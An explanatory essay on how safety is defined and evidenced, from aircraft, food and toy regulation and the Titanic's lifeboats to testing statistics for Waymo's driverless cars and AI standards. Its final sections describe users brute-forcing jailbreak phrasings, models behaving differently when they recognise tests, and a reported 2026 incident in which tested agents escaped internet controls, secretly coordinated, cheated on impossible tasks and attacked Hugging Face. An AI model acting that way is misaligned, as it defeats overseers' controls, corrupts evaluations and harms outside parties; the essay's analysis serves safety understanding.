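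Manufacturers must assume that any one part will fail during a flight, even if they have calculated that it almost never will. They may make an exception when any experienced person would agree that the failure could not happen, but they may not use probabilities to argue this. Under the guidance, a calculation alone is generally not enough to show that something is extremely improbable, because both the data and the method are uncertain. When a manufacturer can't check an important assumption, it should make the analysis or design more conservative, or show that the uncertainty doesn't affect the result.

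For emergency evacuation equipment, the FAA requires particular design features or reliability tests instead of relying on failure probabilities. Evacuations can happen in so many ways that it could not define suitable scenarios for calculating the chance that the equipment fails when needed. The FAA also does not consider it feasible to quantify pilots' errors.

All of this depends on correctly judging how severe a failure would be. In 2018 and 2019, two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed and killed 346 people after software acted on a wrong reading from a single sensor. The ban on single failures did not apply because Boeing had classed that malfunction as less than catastrophic, partly on the assumption that pilots would respond correctly within seconds. Congress later told the FAA to seek clearer documentation of failure modes and pilots' response times, and the FAA did so in its 2024 guidance.

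### Ignorance, cost or past accidents?

| Rule | Harm | Accepted chance of harm | Allowance for ignorance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lead in toys (EU) | Poisoning | None stated | Half the value judged safe, but for another reason |
| Small parts in toys | Choking | None stated | None stated |
| Road curves | Leaving the road | None stated | Low assumed friction, chosen mainly for comfort |
| Structures | Collapse | About 7 in 100,000 over 50 years, leaving out human error | Part of the partial factors |
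| Food chemicals | Illness from lifelong intake | "No appreciable risk", without a figure | Division by 100, or by more if data are missing |
| Large aircraft | Two or more deaths | About $10^{-9}$ per flight hour for each failure condition | Ban on single points of failure, and extra caution where data are poor |

A margin that exists because of missing knowledge should shrink as people learn more. The food factor is the clearest example, since toxicologists lower it for chemicals they understand well and raise it for those they don't. FAA guidance also lets aircraft manufacturers relax some precautions after collecting data from aircraft in service, for example by checking a part less often.

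For concrete structures, the Eurocodes allow a safety factor of 1.4 instead of 1.5 when the builder closely controls the concrete's quality and dimensions. This control makes the concrete less variable and also makes engineers more certain about it.

The halved lead limit would not shrink with better knowledge, because it is meant to stop manufacturers from adding lead deliberately. More research on skidding also would not change a friction value that engineers chose for comfort.

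The ban on single points of failure also applies however well engineers know a part. It still helps with what they don't know. Engineers can have ten million hours of data on a valve and still know little about whether a mechanic might one day install it backwards. A second, separate valve helps with both ordinary failures and installation mistakes. The ban is also easy to check, because an inspector can ask what happens if each part fails, without having to trust anyone's failure rates.

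Ease of inspection clearly influences the toy rules. An X-ray device can measure the total lead in many materials, and CPSC reports that approving such devices has made testing cheaper. European lawmakers based the limit for bisphenol A, a chemical used in plastics, on the smallest amount that existing tests can measure. The same regulation bans 34 related chemicals because they might disrupt hormones, so some toy rules do cover harms that haven't been proven.

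Many safety rules were written in response to accidents. The FAA added limits on hidden failures in 2024 because such failures had played a part in previous accidents. For example, a backup system may stop working months before the crew needs it and discovers the fault. Where a hidden failure plus one other could destroy the aircraft, the manufacturer must now show that more protection is impractical and that, if the hidden failure has already happened, the remaining chance of catastrophe is no more than about $10^{-5}$ per hour. Although accidents prompted this rule, it also covers combinations of failures that have never caused a crash.

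The evidence therefore supports a modest version of Möller's claim. The food and aircraft rules contain precautions that make little sense except as protection against missing knowledge, and the rules for structures contain some. The toy and road rules give much weaker support. None of these five sets of rules refutes the Bayesians, who would take the same precautions but count the missing knowledge as part of the risk.

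### Standards above the rules

Some standards sit above the rules for particular products and define safety for many fields. ISO/IEC Guide 51, a guide for people who write standards, defines safety as freedom from risk that is not tolerable. Its definition of harm is broader than Varshney's because it covers damage to property and the environment as well as injury to people, and it has no threshold of severity. The guide also discourages using "safe" as a label, since buyers may take it to mean that nothing can go wrong, and recommends "protective helmet" instead of "safety helmet".

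To reduce risk, Guide 51 recommends that designers first remove hazards from the design, then add guards and protective devices, and only then rely on warnings and instructions. This order resembles the engineers' preference for inherently safe design. Its definition of safety does not mention epistemic uncertainty, so missing knowledge matters only if it changes the estimate of risk or the level people will tolerate.

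IEC 61508 turns tolerable risk into targets for electronic protection systems, such as one that shuts a valve when the pressure gets too high. It has four safety integrity levels (SILs), with SIL 4 the strictest.

| Level | Chance of failing when needed, for systems used rarely | Dangerous failures per hour, for systems in frequent or continuous use |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | $10^{-6}$ to $10^{-5}$ |
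| SIL 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | $10^{-7}$ to $10^{-6}$ |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | $10^{-8}$ to $10^{-7}$ |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | $10^{-9}$ to $10^{-8}$ |

In an invented example, the pressure in a tank gets dangerously high once every ten years, and the tank would burst without protection. The owner will tolerate one burst in 50,000 years. The protection may therefore fail only once in 5,000 times it is needed, which requires SIL 3. If the owner adds a separate mechanical valve that works 99 times in 100, the electronic system may fail once in 50 times, and SIL 1 is enough. Like the calculation for the two pumps, this one assumes that the valve and the electronics do not fail for the same reason.

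The failure rates in IEC 61508 apply to random hardware faults, such as a component that burns out. A mistake in a design or program causes the same failure whenever the same conditions recur, so the standard requires stricter methods of development and checking at higher safety integrity levels (SILs). It also does not allow equipment without a backup to claim SIL 4, however low its calculated failure rate. So although Guide 51's definition leaves out epistemic uncertainty, engineers who follow IEC 61508 still take precautions against it.

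### How much risk is tolerable?

Both standards leave open how much risk people should tolerate. The National Academies describe this as a difficult question that engineers, companies, regulators and the public have to settle together. The answer depends on what people use a machine for, so the tolerable risk for the same aircraft may differ between airline and military service.

The tolerable level of risk also changes as a technology matures. The Wright brothers accepted a much higher risk than any passenger would today, and a regulator applying the modern standard would have stopped them from flying. In 2022, the fatality risk on commercial jets was 0.11 per million flights, so a person who took one flight a day would on average have a fatal accident after about 25,000 years. The National Academies warn that setting the tolerable risk too high endangers people, but that setting it too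 low can hold back innovation.

How much risk is tolerable also depends on who bears it. Britain's Health and Safety Executive has suggested that the highest tolerable risk of death is about 1 in 1,000 a year for workers, and 1 in 10,000 for members of the public who have a risk imposed on them. Even below these limits, employers must still reduce the risk where this is reasonably practicable.

Under Guide 51's definition, a product can become unsafe without changing. A car without seat belts carries about the same risk on a given road as it did in 1955, but people no longer tolerate that risk in a new car. Under Varshney's definition, the car is as safe as it was then, and the public has become more demanding. Guide 51's definition is closer to how regulators use the word "safe", because they have to decide whether to allow a product, while Varshney's is more useful to a designer comparing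 the safety of two products.

### The *Titanic*'s lifeboats

The *Titanic* complied with the British lifeboat rules. The Board of Trade had written them in 1894, when the largest liners were about 13,000 tons. The rules set the number of boats by the ship's tonnage, with a single top class for ships of 10,000 tons and upwards. The *Titanic*, at more than 46,000 tons, therefore needed no more boats than a 10,000-ton ship. It had to carry 16 boats and some extra capacity, enough for about 960 people. It carried 20 boats with room for 1,178, but about 2,200 people were on board.

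Inspectors could easily check a ship's tonnage, which gave a rough idea of how many people it might carry. But the scale had no entry for the much larger ships that came later. The rules also let owners carry fewer of the extra boats if a ship had good watertight compartments. Hansson says that improving an early barrier is no excuse for reducing a later one.

Officials had considered extending the scale. Sir Alfred Chalmers, the Board's former nautical adviser, told the British inquiry that he saw no need for more boats because the record of losses at sea showed that travel by liner was very safe. That argument was reasonable if safety means only low risk, but the record came mostly from smaller ships and could not show how a ship of 46,000 tons would fare after hitting an iceberg.

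More boats alone would not have saved everyone. Only about 700 people survived, although the boats had room for 1,178, because the crew had little time and launched many of them partly empty. After the disaster, a 1914 international convention required lifeboat places for everyone on board. That rule works for a ship of any size because the number of places required depends on the number of people aboard instead of the ship's tonnage.

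### A pass mark or a definition that travels?

A rule for one kind of product can settle disputes about its safety because compliance can be measured. Two laboratories that measure the lead in a toy, for example, should get nearly the same result. The manufacturer does not need a theory of risk to comply, and a regulator can take the toy off the market if it fails. If two analysts applied Varshney's definition to the same toy, they might disagree about how bad a small loss of intelligence is, how likely it is and how much uncertainty remains. Neither could use the definition to determine when the toy is safe enough to sell.

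But rules can leave gaps, and they can be slow to change. According to the FAA, different aircraft systems had different safety criteria, many dating from 1970. As manufacturers connected these systems, they became unsure which criteria applied, and a hazard could be covered by neither set. In 1999, accident investigators recommended that new airliners be able to land safely after a control surface jams in almost any position. The American rule that addresses this took effect in September 2024. In the meantime, the FAA covered some new technology by writing special conditions for particular aircraft.

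The general definition applies to a new technology immediately, since it needs no list of hazards. It can also help officials notice what a rule has missed. A Board of Trade official who asked what would happen if the *Titanic*'s hull failed would have found that more than 1,000 people had no place in a boat. The definition would not have determined whether the law should require a place for all of them, because that depends on how much risk people will tolerate and what they will pay to reduce it.

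Some laws combine specific limits with a general safety requirement. The European Union does this for toys, because somebody may invent a toy with a hazard that no limit covers. The 2025 toy regulation also expects makers of digitally connected toys to consider risks to children's mental health, and it leaves the specific hazards of artificial intelligence to the AI Act. It sets a numerical limit on the lead that a talking doll's paint may release, but not on the distress that the doll's conversation may cause.

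## What evidence shows that a system with a learned component is safe?

An aircraft manufacturer must show that the rate of catastrophic failure is below one in a billion flight hours. For a system of pumps and valves, engineers can estimate the failure rate by combining the failure records of the parts. A neural network has no separate parts with such records, so the most direct evidence comes from running the whole system and counting its failures. If it never fails, a short calculation gives the highest failure rate that is still plausible.

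### Three divided by the number of trials

Suppose a system has come through $n$ independent trials without a failure, and each trial had the same unknown probability $p$ of failing. The chance of such a record is $(1-p)^n$, which gets smaller as $p$ gets larger. The 95% upper bound is the value of $p$ at which the record would have had only a 5% chance:

$$(1-p)^n=0.05,\quad\text{so}\quad n\ln(1-p)=\ln 0.05\approx -3.$$

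When $p$ is small, $\ln(1-p)$ is very close to $-p$, which gives

$$p\approx\frac{3}{n}.$$

A thousand trials without a failure give an upper bound of 0.3% on the failure rate. The true rate could be far lower, even zero, but the trials alone cannot show that. This uncertainty is epistemic because more trials would reduce it.

A Bayesian who starts by treating every rate from 0% to 100% as equally likely gets almost the same bound, $3/(n+1)$. Under that assumption, after $n$ trials without a failure, the chance of getting through another $n$ without one is only about one half. Better starting information can help a great deal. Machine B's owner knew that its rate was either 0% or 2%, so after 200 harmless uses it was almost certainly 0%. The developer of a new learned system rarely knows anything so definite beforehand.

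### Testing for 340,000 years

The same rule applies to failure rates per hour. Showing a rate below $10^{-9}$ per hour would require 3 billion hours of operation without a failure, which would take about 340,000 years with one unit or 340 years with a thousand units running side by side.

Butler and Finelli made a similar calculation at NASA in 1993, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. Their example was a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight. One unit would run for 1.14 million years on average before failing. With 10,000 units running at once, the first failure would take 114 years on average.

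They also asked whether fixing bugs during testing would help. In one experiment, a program's chance of failing on each input fell from 98% to less than 0.1% as testers removed bugs. If that trend continued, testers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years. Testing faster than real time helps with programs that seldom receive an input, but flight controls receive ten or more every second. Testers must also check whether each answer is right.

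Littlewood and Strigini (1993) explain in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* why reliability improves more slowly as testing continues. The faults that cause the most failures tend to show up first, so each later fault takes longer to find, and fixing it improves the program less. In one military-style command system, total testing time rose nearly twelvefold between the 40th failure and the 130th, while the estimated average time to the next failure rose less than fourfold. In some other large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

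Littlewood and Strigini argue that a manufacturer might meet the aircraft target of $10^{-9}$ failures per hour and still be unable to demonstrate it by testing. They do not think the target is absurd, since at that rate a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure in 30 years.

### How many miles without a death?

Road deaths are common enough to make the task less hopeless. In 2022, about 1.34 people died on American roads for every 100 million miles driven. By the rule of three, a driverless fleet would need to drive about 224 million miles without a death to show that its rate is lower. The government's early estimate for 2024 was about 1.2, which raises the required distance to 250 million miles. Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation published the best-known version of this calculation in 2016, using an earlier rate of 1.09 to get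 275 million miles.

Showing that a system meets a stricter target takes more driving. *A Comprehensive Mathematical and System-Level Analysis of Autonomous Vehicle Timelines* (2025) calculates the distance needed to show a death rate half that of human drivers, then doubles it as a safety factor to get 844 million miles.

These distances assume that nobody dies. If driverless cars were only 20% safer than human drivers, they would kill people during the test, and it would take about 5 billion miles to have an even chance of detecting the difference. At the 2022 rate, human drivers would average 67 deaths over that distance and the driverless cars 54. Human drivers would have 54 or fewer deaths by chance about one time in twenty.

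Less severe crashes happen more often, so it takes fewer miles of driving to detect a difference in their rate. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020) made this point when Waymo had only 6.1 million miles of automated driving with trained people on board to analyse. That was enough to detect moderate or large differences in the rate of minor collisions, but not in the rate of severe ones.

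### After an update, or in a new city

The rule of three also assumes that $p$ stays the same, but a software update may change it. Littlewood and Strigini point out that a repair can introduce a new fault, and that there is no limit to how much worse the new fault could be. They think people can become confident in a repair only by running the repaired program for a long time without a failure.

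How much driving is needed to test an update depends on the kind of fault. In an invented example, an update has a 1% chance of adding a fault that kills one person per million miles. After five million miles without a death, the chance that the fault is present falls below 1 in 10,000. If the update instead had a 50% chance of adding a fault that kills one person per 100 million miles, the same five million miles would lower that chance only to 49%. A short trial after each update can therefore catch a disastrous fault. For faults that kill more rarely, the developer has to argue that the new version is similar enough to the old one for the old version's miles to count as evidence.

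Waymo combines the miles from all its software versions in its published results, because splitting the miles by version would leave too few for reliable comparisons. It notes that recent miles make up a growing share of the total and that it assesses each new release separately before use.

A new city raises the same problem, because a program's failure rate also depends on where people use it. The table applies the rule of three to Waymo's figures up to June 2026 for the three cities where it reports no crash with a serious injury or death. The rates are per million miles.

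| | Miles driven (millions) | Upper bound for Waymo | Human drivers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles | 67.1 | 0.045 | 0.15 |
| Austin | 21.1 | 0.14 | 0.17 |
| Atlanta | 8.6 | 0.35 | 0.22 |

Waymo lists a 100% reduction for all three cities. In Los Angeles, even the upper bound on Waymo's rate is less than a third of the human rate, so Waymo's rate is almost certainly lower. The difference in Austin is barely large enough to detect. In Atlanta, Waymo's record is perfect, but its true rate could still be higher than the human one. It may still be reasonable to expect good results there because the cars did well in the other cities, but that expectation relies on Atlanta being similar to them.

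Freeways were another new environment. According to *Data*, a news article from Tucson, Waymo paused its freeway service in May 2026 to fix how its cars dealt with construction sites. Federal records showed no crashes at such sites in Phoenix, so the company had evidently found a reason for concern before one appeared in the crash statistics.

### What Waymo's record shows

By the end of June 2026, Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a person at the wheel in those three cities, Phoenix and the San Francisco Bay Area. It compares its number of crashes, regardless of fault, with the number human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas.

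It reports 82% fewer crashes with any injury and 95% fewer with a serious injury or death. The 95% figure comes from about 3 Waymo crashes, where human drivers would have had 58. With so few crashes, the true reduction could be anywhere from about 85% to 99%. For crashes with any injury, of which Waymo had roughly 183, the range is about 79% to 85%.

The size of the reduction varies a lot by type of crash.

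| Crashes with any injury | Expected for human drivers | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicles meeting at an intersection | 404 | 15 | 96% |
| One vehicle running into the back of another | 169 | 88 | 48% |
| Waymo or human-driven car hitting a pedestrian | 93 | 7 | 93% |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 | 97% |
| Cyclist | 65 | 9 | 86% |

Rear-end crashes fell least, probably because a car can do little to avoid being hit from behind. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* reviewed 78 crashes between August 2025 and March 2026 that caused an injury or set off an airbag. In 48 of them, another vehicle rear-ended the Waymo. However, the review relied on Waymo's own descriptions of the crashes.

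These ranges account for chance but not for errors in the human figures. Police records miss many crashes, so Waymo raises the human injury rate on the assumption that 32% of injury crashes go unreported. Without that adjustment, Waymo would still have fewer injury crashes than human drivers, but the reduction would be about 74% instead of 82%. Waymo makes no such adjustment for serious injuries.

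*Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) describes two peer-reviewed papers by Kusano and colleagues that reached similar results. The first found 80% fewer injury crashes over 7.1 million miles, and the second, which covered 56.7 million miles, also found the largest reduction at intersections. Kris Kusano oversees safety data research at Waymo, so the research was not independent of the company.

*Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), a study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which American insurers fund, covers about 50 million driverless miles up to 2024. It counted only the 22% of company-reported crashes that the researchers judged an ordinary driver would have reported to the police. Waymo had 68% fewer of these crashes than human drivers and 81% fewer with injuries. The 68% figure is based on 64 crashes, so chance alone gives it a range of roughly 60%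 to 75%. The reduction was only 35% in San Francisco, and in Austin, where the sample was small, Waymo's crash rate was 4% higher than that of human drivers.

The agreement on injuries, 81% in one study and 82% in the other, is the best reason to believe Waymo's figures. It does not extend to other companies, whose crash rates IIHS could not calculate because federal rules require them to report crashes but not miles driven.

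### Compared with which drivers?

Waymo's comparison group includes drunk drivers, tired drivers and people in old cars. Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) cites critics who say that comparing Waymo's cars with the average car mainly shows how well automatic emergency braking works.

Insurance claims offer partial evidence that a system with a learned component is safe. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) describes a study of claims over 25.3 million miles by the insurer Swiss Re and Waymo. Waymo had 92% fewer injury claims than drivers in general, and 90% fewer than drivers of recent models with modern safety equipment. That equipment, which critics credit for the difference, therefore explains only a small part of it. Emergency braking also mostly prevents a car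 from hitting the one in front, whereas Waymo's largest gains are at intersections.

Nobody has made the same comparison with sober, attentive drivers, because no records show how many miles they drive. Waymo has compared its software with a model of such a driver in simulation. The right baseline depends on whose driving the cars replace. If they replace a mix of good and bad drivers, the average driver is the right baseline for estimating lives saved. But a careful driver deciding whether to take a driverless taxi would want to know how it compares with her own driving.

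Evidence of safety also depends on the conditions in which the system operated. L.A. Times' *L.A. now has more driverless cars, involved in more crashes* (2026) quotes Matthew Raifman, who studies driverless cars at Berkeley. He thinks they are probably quite a bit safer than human drivers in most conditions, but only where companies now allow them to operate. None of Waymo's five areas gets much snow, and its published comparison leaves out freeways.

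Waymo's comparison with human drivers also leaves out some harm. In October 2025, a routing error sent a Waymo onto a freeway near San Francisco that it was not equipped to use, and it stopped in a lane. Understanding AI reports that two minutes later, an SUV swerved around the Waymo and hit a pickup truck, which broke through a railing and fell more than 15 feet. Two people complained of back pain. The comparison includes only crashes in which something touches the Waymo, because police records count human drivers' crashes that way. This crash would be left out for that reason, and also because it happened on a freeway.

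The rule is fair for comparing crash rates. But stopping in the wrong place is a typical mistake for a cautious driverless car, and a count that excludes the effects on other vehicles will make such mistakes look less harmful than they are. Infobae reports a broader complaint from Phil Koopman, a safety specialist at Carnegie Mellon University, that companies can use summary figures as publicity that plays down unusual cases.

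### What the miles cannot yet show about deaths

Waymo does not publish a separate comparison for deaths, because it has not driven far enough for a statistically significant result. The L.A. Times describes two fatal crashes in the areas and period that the figures cover. In San Francisco, a collision involving at least five vehicles and an empty Waymo killed one person. In Arizona, a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo, fell into the road and died after being hit by another car. Waymo did not appear to be at fault in either case.

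Two deaths in 271.3 million miles is a rate of 0.74 per 100 million miles. Allowing for chance, the true rate could be from about 0.09 to 2.7, and the national rate of 1.34 is well inside that range. Drivers at the national rate would have had two deaths or fewer over this distance about 30% of the time.

Counting only the deaths that Waymo caused would favour Waymo, because the national rate of 1.34 deaths per 100 million miles includes deaths in which a given driver was blameless. If Waymo caused none, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 1.1 per 100 million miles, but comparing that with 1.34 would be unfair. The national rate also covers country roads and freeways, so it is a poor match for city driving in any case.

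The large drop in serious injuries makes a drop in deaths likely, but it is not a measurement of deaths. If Waymo's three serious crashes include its two fatal ones, as its definition implies, then two of the three killed somebody. Three crashes are far too few to tell whether that proportion is due to chance or whether the crashes Waymo fails to avoid are especially deadly. In a simulation of past fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona, Waymo's software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who started it, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. These results are encouraging, but they depend on how realistic the simulation was and cover only crashes that human drivers have.

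A driverless fleet can also fail in ways that human drivers cannot. Waymo's fleet has nearly 4,000 cars, according to Infobae. If they all receive the same faulty update, their failures will not be independent, and a good record from the month before will be weak evidence of how safe they are after the update. As with machine B, one unknown fact affects every use.

### Faults, and hazards without faults

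Since testing alone can't establish very low failure rates, safety standards also require particular methods of design and checking. IEC 61508, the general standard for electronic protection systems, is one example. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* notes that the standard highly recommends statistical testing at its strictest level, but acknowledges that such testing can hardly demonstrate very high reliability.

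ISO 26262 adapts the approach of IEC 61508 to road vehicles. It deals with faults, such as a broken sensor or a programming mistake. Both standards limit the rate of random hardware failures and require stricter development and checking where a design mistake could do more harm.

A neural network can be dangerous without having any fault in this sense. It may mistake a pedestrian for a shadow even though the computer carried out every calculation correctly. ISO 21448 covers this kind of hazard. The National Academies describe the standard as addressing foreseeable misuse, as well as systems that work as intended but meet situations beyond their abilities. The Tesla that failed to brake for a white truck met such a situation, because its designers had never equipped it to recognise a truck crossing its path.

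ISO 21448 sorts situations by whether they are hazardous and whether the developers know about them. Under the standard, developers should make the known hazards less dangerous and search for the unknown ones. That search is explicitly meant to reduce epistemic uncertainty, so ISO 21448 is closer to the general definition of safety than ISO 26262 is.

The standard even contains the rule of three. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025) quotes its formula for the distance that a vehicle has to drive without hazardous behaviour:

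$$\tau=-\frac{\ln\alpha}{A_H}.$$

Here $A_H$ is the highest acceptable rate of hazardous behaviour and $\alpha$ is the accepted chance of passing a vehicle that is exactly at that limit. With $\alpha$ at 5%, the required test distance is $3/A_H$. If hazardous behaviour occurs before the end, the vehicle fails, and the developer may not extend the test. Allowing one extension after a single failure, to the distance at which one failure would normally be acceptable, would raise the chance of passing a vehicle at the limit from 5% to about 7.6%.

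The formula gives the distance to drive but not the conditions to drive in. A car could meet the requirement by driving $\tau$ miles on dry, empty roads, which would show almost nothing about its safety in rain or crowds. The developer therefore has to argue separately that the test covers the situations that matter, including hazardous ones that nobody has identified, although no test can fully establish this.

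Deliberately difficult tests can find such hazards faster than ordinary driving. In *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested Autoware.Universe, an open-source driving system, in simulation and on a track in Michigan. The system showed only 6 of the 14 driving skills tested. It crashed about once every 330 miles, roughly 1,000 times as often as an average human driver, and the tests revealed several previously unknown dangerous situations. Failing tests like these can clearly show that a system is unsafe, but passing them is weaker evidence of safety because the developers may have prepared for the tests.

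### Arguing that a system is safe

Developers combine all this evidence in a safety case, a written argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. For a driverless taxi, they might claim that the car will stop for pedestrians. They would support this with test results for the cameras, the network and the brakes, and with reasons why those tests represent the streets where the taxi will drive. Waymo uses a safety case to decide whether to release its cars, and later checks that decision against the crash statistics.

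In 2023, Simon Burton and Benjamin Herd distinguished three kinds of uncertainty that weaken such arguments for machine learning: uncertainty about the context the argument assumes, about the evidence, and about whether the evidence supports the claim. In the taxi example, the list of things the car might encounter could be incomplete, or the people who labelled the test images could have overlooked some pedestrians. The network could also detect 99.9% of pedestrians in separate images but miss the same child for a whole second, which would matter far more than a thousand scattered misses.

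Burton and Herd conclude that developers need both numerical evidence and reasoned argument, and should keep revising the argument after the system goes into use. Their approach treats epistemic uncertainty as a property of the whole argument, in which a network's own uncertainty estimate can be at most one piece of evidence.

A safety case can look more convincing than it is. If it depends on ten separate claims and each has a 95% chance of being true, the chance that all ten are true is about 60%. A good safety case reduces this problem by using independent lines of evidence, so that one false claim does not undermine the conclusion. The people who write a safety case usually want to release the product, which is a good reason for someone else to check it.

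### Artificial intelligence in cars and aircraft

ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, extends the two road-vehicle standards to artificial intelligence. It is a publicly available specification, a preliminary document that ISO can issue sooner than a full standard. Developers who follow it build a safety argument for the learned component, set requirements for its training and test data, and monitor it in use. These steps mainly address epistemic uncertainty, since gaps in the data limit what the developer can know and what the model can learn. ISO 26262 still covers random hardware failures.

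To check whether a dataset meets a requirement for completeness, Vonderhaar and colleagues propose writing a structured description of everything the model should recognise, in their case emergency vehicles, and comparing the training images with it. This would reveal that a dataset has no ambulances at night, for example, but not that it lacks a kind of vehicle the description also left out.

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency published guidance in 2024 on machine learning systems that assist people or work alongside them. The agency asks applicants to define the conditions in which the system will operate, show that their data represent those conditions, and give a numerical bound on how much worse the model could perform on new data than in training. The first two requirements address missing knowledge about the world. The bound addresses the uncertainty from having a limited number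 of examples, and it holds only if the new data come from the same distribution as the training data.

Such bounds are far looser than the targets for aircraft. A network that classified a million independent test images without a mistake would have an upper bound of 3 errors per million images. Butler and Finelli calculated that a flight-control program with ten inputs a second would be allowed to fail on at most about 3 in $10^{15}$ of them, which is a billion times stricter. The comparison somewhat overstates the gap, because a single misread image would rarely cause a crash, but designers still need something besides the network to catch its errors, such as a conventional program that checks its output or a pilot with time to respond.

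The National Academies concluded in 2025 that safety-critical machine learning needs new standards, regulations and testing methods. They suggested something like a driving test in varied light and weather, with an independent body regularly changing the scenarios so that developers could not design for them. Test tracks could never cover enough conditions, so developers would also need accurate simulations, which they could check against results from the tracks. The independent body would also collect reports of crashes and near misses.

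They also want manufacturers to demonstrate safety before a product is widely used, instead of regulators investigating after accidents. American aviation already works more or less this way, since the FAA takes part early in the design of a new system, while the regulator for cars usually becomes involved near the end. The rule of three limits this reform, because it requires hundreds of millions of miles of real driving, which nobody can collect before putting cars on the road. Regulators could let a fleet grow in stages, with each stage providing evidence for the next, but the first passengers would still travel when the uncertainty was greatest.

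### How the EU AI Act defines risk

Article 3 of the EU AI Act defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity. The definition does not mention uncertainty. Under a literal reading, two systems with the same failure rate would have the same risk, even if one rate was well established and the other was a guess.

The Act's requirements go further than its definition. Providers of high-risk systems must identify foreseeable risks as well as known ones, use data that represent the people and places concerned, and keep collecting evidence once the system is in use. These steps all reduce epistemic uncertainty, although the Act presents them as ways to manage risk. The Act leaves most of the detailed requirements for cars and aircraft to the existing laws for those industries.

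A provider could still comply with the definition by reporting a single probability without saying how little evidence supports it. For Atlanta, it would report zero serious crashes per million miles. A regulator who also asked for the upper bound would learn that the rate could be as high as 0.35, which is above the rate for human drivers.

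## Does the definition work for general-purpose models and agents?

The upper bound for Atlanta relied on two advantages of driving. People can easily recognise a serious crash, and every mile is another trial of much the same task. Developers of general-purpose models, which can write, translate, program and give advice, have neither advantage. Many of them now also offer agents, which are models that act through software tools, for instance by running programs or sending emails, often over many steps that nobody checks individually.

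Varshney applied the general definition to models with a fixed task and a known set of possible outputs. The definition should also cover agents, but only if harm, probability and missing knowledge still have definite meanings when the task is open-ended.

### Outcomes nobody can list

A program that chooses between flu, pneumonia and tuberculosis has three possible outputs, and a hospital can rate the harm of each mistake. A language model assembles its answer from tokens, which are words or parts of words. With 50,000 tokens to choose from, it could produce about $10^{940}$ different answers of 200 tokens.

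Developers can apply the definition without listing every possible outcome, because expected harm is an average and they can estimate it from a sample. The difficulty is finding a sample that represents future use. In *International AI Safety Report 2026*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) use the term "open-ended domains" for settings with too many possible situations for developers to anticipate and test. Last month's conversations are a good guide to next month's only if people keep using the model for the same things, and their use can change quickly when the model gains a new skill or tool.

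Standard tests are a poor substitute for such a sample. The *International AI Safety Report* describes a study in which language models trained to sound warm became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as giving unsafe medical advice. They still scored about as well on standard tests as more reliable models.

Harm means the same thing for general-purpose models and agents. Someone still has to choose a threshold and a baseline, as with loans or chatbots, and the severity of the harm still depends on what happens to people. For example, the same paragraph about overdoses can help a nurse and endanger someone in distress.

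### Users who want the system to fail

Some users of a language model try to get a dangerous answer, whereas patients do not try to get a wrong diagnosis. Suppose one phrasing in a million of a forbidden request gets past the model's safeguards. A user who asks once has a one-in-a-million chance of success, but a user who runs a program to try a million different phrasings has a 63% chance and can then publish the phrasing that worked.

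The failure rate depends on how hard people try to bypass a model's safeguards, as well as on the model. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) points out that users got around ChatGPT's safeguards within a day of its release, despite months of detailed evaluation. Worst-case rules suit this problem better than averages because attackers deliberately look for the worst case.

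Statistical bounds from testing can also mislead if a model recognises tests and behaves differently in them. According to the *International AI Safety Report*, models now distinguish tests from real use more often. If a model completes 10,000 tests without a dangerous action, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 0.03% on the rate of such actions. But if the model behaves differently outside tests, that bound applies only to tests. Another 10,000 tests of the same kind would lower the bound without providing any evidence about real use.

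### Harms that have never happened

For the worst harms, there are no past cases from which to estimate a probability. Suppose experts estimate the yearly chance that a model will help somebody start an epidemic that kills ten million people, and their estimates range from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in a billion (invented figures). The expected number of deaths then ranges from 1,000 a year to 0.01. Risk still has a meaning here, but the expected number of deaths is as uncertain as the guessed probability used to calculate it.

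Nearly all of this uncertainty is epistemic, so the second half of the definition matters more than it does for cars. A developer can also act without settling the probability. The *International AI Safety Report* cites research in which filtering the training data kept models from acquiring dangerous biological knowledge. This is inherently safe design, and it helps whichever expert is right, provided the model cannot get the same knowledge elsewhere, such as through an internet search.

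### The agents that attacked Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the cybersecurity skills of several models under reduced safeguards. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the models got past controls designed to keep them off the internet. They broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems and those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

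*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by the AI evaluation organisation METR, found that about 1,200 agents had communicated with one another although OpenAI meant to isolate them. About 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. The test's designers had not foreseen this cooperation, and some of their tasks were unintentionally impossible. Agents given those tasks looked for ways to cheat, and METR thinks they joined the attack mainly to learn how the test was scored.

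These figures are approximate. METR's investigators spent six days at OpenAI and had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable. Their data was also missing a small part of the activity.

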